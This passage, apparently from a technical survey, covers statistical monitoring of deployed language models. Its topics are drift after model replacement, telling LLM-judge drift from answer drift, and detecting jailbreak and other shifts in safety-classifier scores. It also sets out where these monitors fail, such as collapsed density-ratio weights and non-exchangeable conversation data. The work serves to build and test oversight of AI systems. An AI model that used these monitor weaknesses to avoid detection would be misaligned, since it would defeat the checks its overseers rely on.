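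The same applies when a new model replaces an old one. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, studied a question-answering system whose answer sets should miss the correct answer at most 10% of the time. After a switch to a weaker model, the miss rate was 9.9% when they recalibrated on fresh questions and 16.4% when they kept using the old model's scores.

Their monitor bets directly on misses and raises an alarm if there is enough evidence that the miss rate exceeds a certified limit. In replays of recorded model scores, it detected all 210 harmful changes within 5,000 questions and raised no alarms in 222 replays with harmless changes or no change. But after the switch of models, the limit was 17.5% because it had to allow for chance variation in only 100 calibration questions, so a miss rate of 16.4% would be within the limit.

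Users of a hosted model may not know when it has changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes how the configuration behind a model can drift while its name stays the same. This makes alarms hard to interpret for companies that use one language model, called a judge, to grade the answers of another, because a fall in grades can mean either that the answers have become worse or that the judge has become stricter.

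*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these explanations with a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. The current judge regrades one of them at regular intervals. Only a change in the judge can systematically alter the gap between its grades and the human ones, so a separate martingale tests whether that gap has changed. If this martingale raises an alarm before the main monitor or shortly after it, the method attributes the change to the judge. It did so in all 60 runs in which a new version replaced the judge, and in 110 of 120 runs in which a stricter grading prompt had affected the main monitor. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary test at the 5% level on a moving window, raised false alarms in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

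Li's guarantee assumes that the judge's average gap at the start is known exactly. If the judge's grades vary at random, a single pass through the graded answers only estimates that average. A gambler can eventually profit from the error in that estimate, as with any fixed reference set.

### A monitor for safety classifiers

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Jun Wen Leong monitored the scores of four classifiers that detect harmful prompts. Two were small models with 86 million parameters, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two were large language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The five kinds of shifted prompts included paraphrased harmful requests, mixed-language prompts, and known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules). Leong tested each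 classifier on each kind of shift with 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for a total of 800 runs.

The main detector is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, not a conformal martingale. It measures the largest difference between the cumulative distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores and that of the same number of scores from the start of the stream. Leong set the alarm threshold by simulation, at the 97th percentile of the highest values in 50 streams without a shift.

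The detector succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), meaning that it raised its first alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. It eventually raised an alarm in every shifted stream, so all 106 failures involved false alarms. With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. False-alarm rates ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa, but the streams used to measure these rates shared prompts with those used to set the thresholds.

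Leong tested large, artificial shifts. Most replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, which is the difference these classifiers are built to detect. The results therefore don't show how well the monitor would detect gradual changes in real traffic, or whether it would detect a loss of accuracy. In one of the five conditions, the software also cut texts off after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in two thirds of the examples.

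Leong set the DeBERTa monitor's threshold on prompts from one source and then tested it on harmless prompts from five, including computer code and creative writing. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample reduced it to 2.6%. A conformal test would also raise too many false alarms in this setting, because prompts from five sources are not exchangeable with reference prompts from one.

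Very little published work applies conformal martingales to streams of language-model scores. One example is Leong's second detector, the monitor with 500 fixed reference scores mentioned earlier, which starts a new martingale at every prompt. Leong does not prove that the detector limits false alarms, because the p-values share a reference set and the correction for multiple martingales covers only 50 steps. It was also less sensitive for the large classifiers. When the share of shifted prompts rose gradually to 20%, it detected 13% of the shifts for Llama Guard, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected 97%.

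Other recent work addresses only part of this problem. Liu and colleagues mention changes in the questions that users ask language models, but they don't test their martingale on text. *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential tests to the steps of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools), but its e-values are not based on conformal p-values.

### Density ratios in high-dimensional embeddings

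Weighted p-values depend on an estimate of the density ratio. After an alarm, Leong estimated it with a logistic regression trained to distinguish old prompts from new ones by their embeddings. For three of the four classifiers, this had almost no effect.

The embeddings contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers, but there were only about 500 prompts. With that many features, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups of that size, even if they were divided at random. The classifier therefore gave every reference prompt a probability near zero of being new. Leong's method raises any weight below 0.1 to 0.1, so all 300 reference prompts ended up with the same weight, which is equivalent to no weighting.

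The effective sample size, a standard diagnostic, can hide this failure. It is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each reference observation. A high value is usually a good sign, but 300 equal weights give the maximum of 300 whether the ratio is truly constant or the estimate has collapsed. Checking the classifier on held-out data is more informative. When Leong randomly split Text-Moderation's embeddings of ordinary prompts, the classifier was 94% accurate on its training data, but its held-out AUC was only 0.53.

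Leong partly fixed the problem by using principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each embedding to the 32 directions in which the data vary most. With a 90% target, the prediction sets' coverage on the jailbreak prompts rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 directions, the weights collapsed again for ShieldGemma, and with 128 they collapsed for both models.

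Leong measured this improvement for only one kind of shift. All the reference prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the shift was not a pure covariate shift, and even exact density ratios would not have guaranteed coverage. Embedding dimension alone doesn't explain the collapse, since it didn't occur with DeBERTa, whose embeddings have the same dimension as Text-Moderation's.

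When the weights collapse, weighted p-values become ordinary p-values again. A system such as WATCH would then keep raising alarms about mild covariate shifts it should tolerate.

### Messages, sessions and users

In a conversation, users choose their next message in response to the model's last answer. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that this makes exchangeability hard to justify and that the unit of analysis should be the whole interaction. With the aggressive bet from the earlier example, five p-values of 0.05 in a row were enough to raise an alarm. A single user could therefore cause a false alarm by writing five messages about an unusual topic, even if such conversations are no more common than before.

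*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect with time-series forecasts. Each forecast covered the next 96 time steps, so the errors of two consecutive forecasts depended on 95 of the same values. In simulations with no change, a conformal martingale with a 5% limit on false alarms raised an alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when the errors were independent, but in 58 or 59 when they overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee in this simulation. Messages in a chat overlap too, because the model usually reads the whole conversation so far before each answer.

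The best unit depends on how the data arise:

| Unit | May be exchangeable if | Can fail because |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Requests are unrelated, such as separate documents to classify | Messages in a conversation share a topic and a writer |
| Session | Each session starts afresh and few users return | Frequent users return, or the system remembers earlier sessions |
| User | Users arrive independently from a stable population | News events affect many users, or one person runs many accounts |

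A company that chooses sessions as its unit needs one score per session. It can use the average message score, the highest one, or the score of a randomly chosen message. If the sessions are exchangeable, so are these scores, even when messages within a session depend strongly on each other. If some people return often, the company can keep one random session per user. Scoring sessions instead of messages makes the sample smaller, since 10,000 messages may come from only 500 sessions. Leong also recommends sampling across sessions, but notes that this may not be enough to make the data exchangeable.

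AI agents raise the same issue, because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) therefore calibrates on complete runs. Because tools and document collections change, it also gives more weight to past runs that resemble current ones, but its guarantee is then only approximate. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) recommends recalibrating on fresh data whenever the agent itself changes.

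Even when the unit is a whole run, an alarm can be raised before the run ends. Suppose a company records the highest step score in each of 99 past runs. During a new run, it raises an alarm as soon as any step scores above the fifth-highest of these 99 maxima. This happens exactly when the highest score of the new run has a p-value of at most 0.05. If the runs are exchangeable, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% for the whole run, no matter how many steps it has or how they depend on each other.
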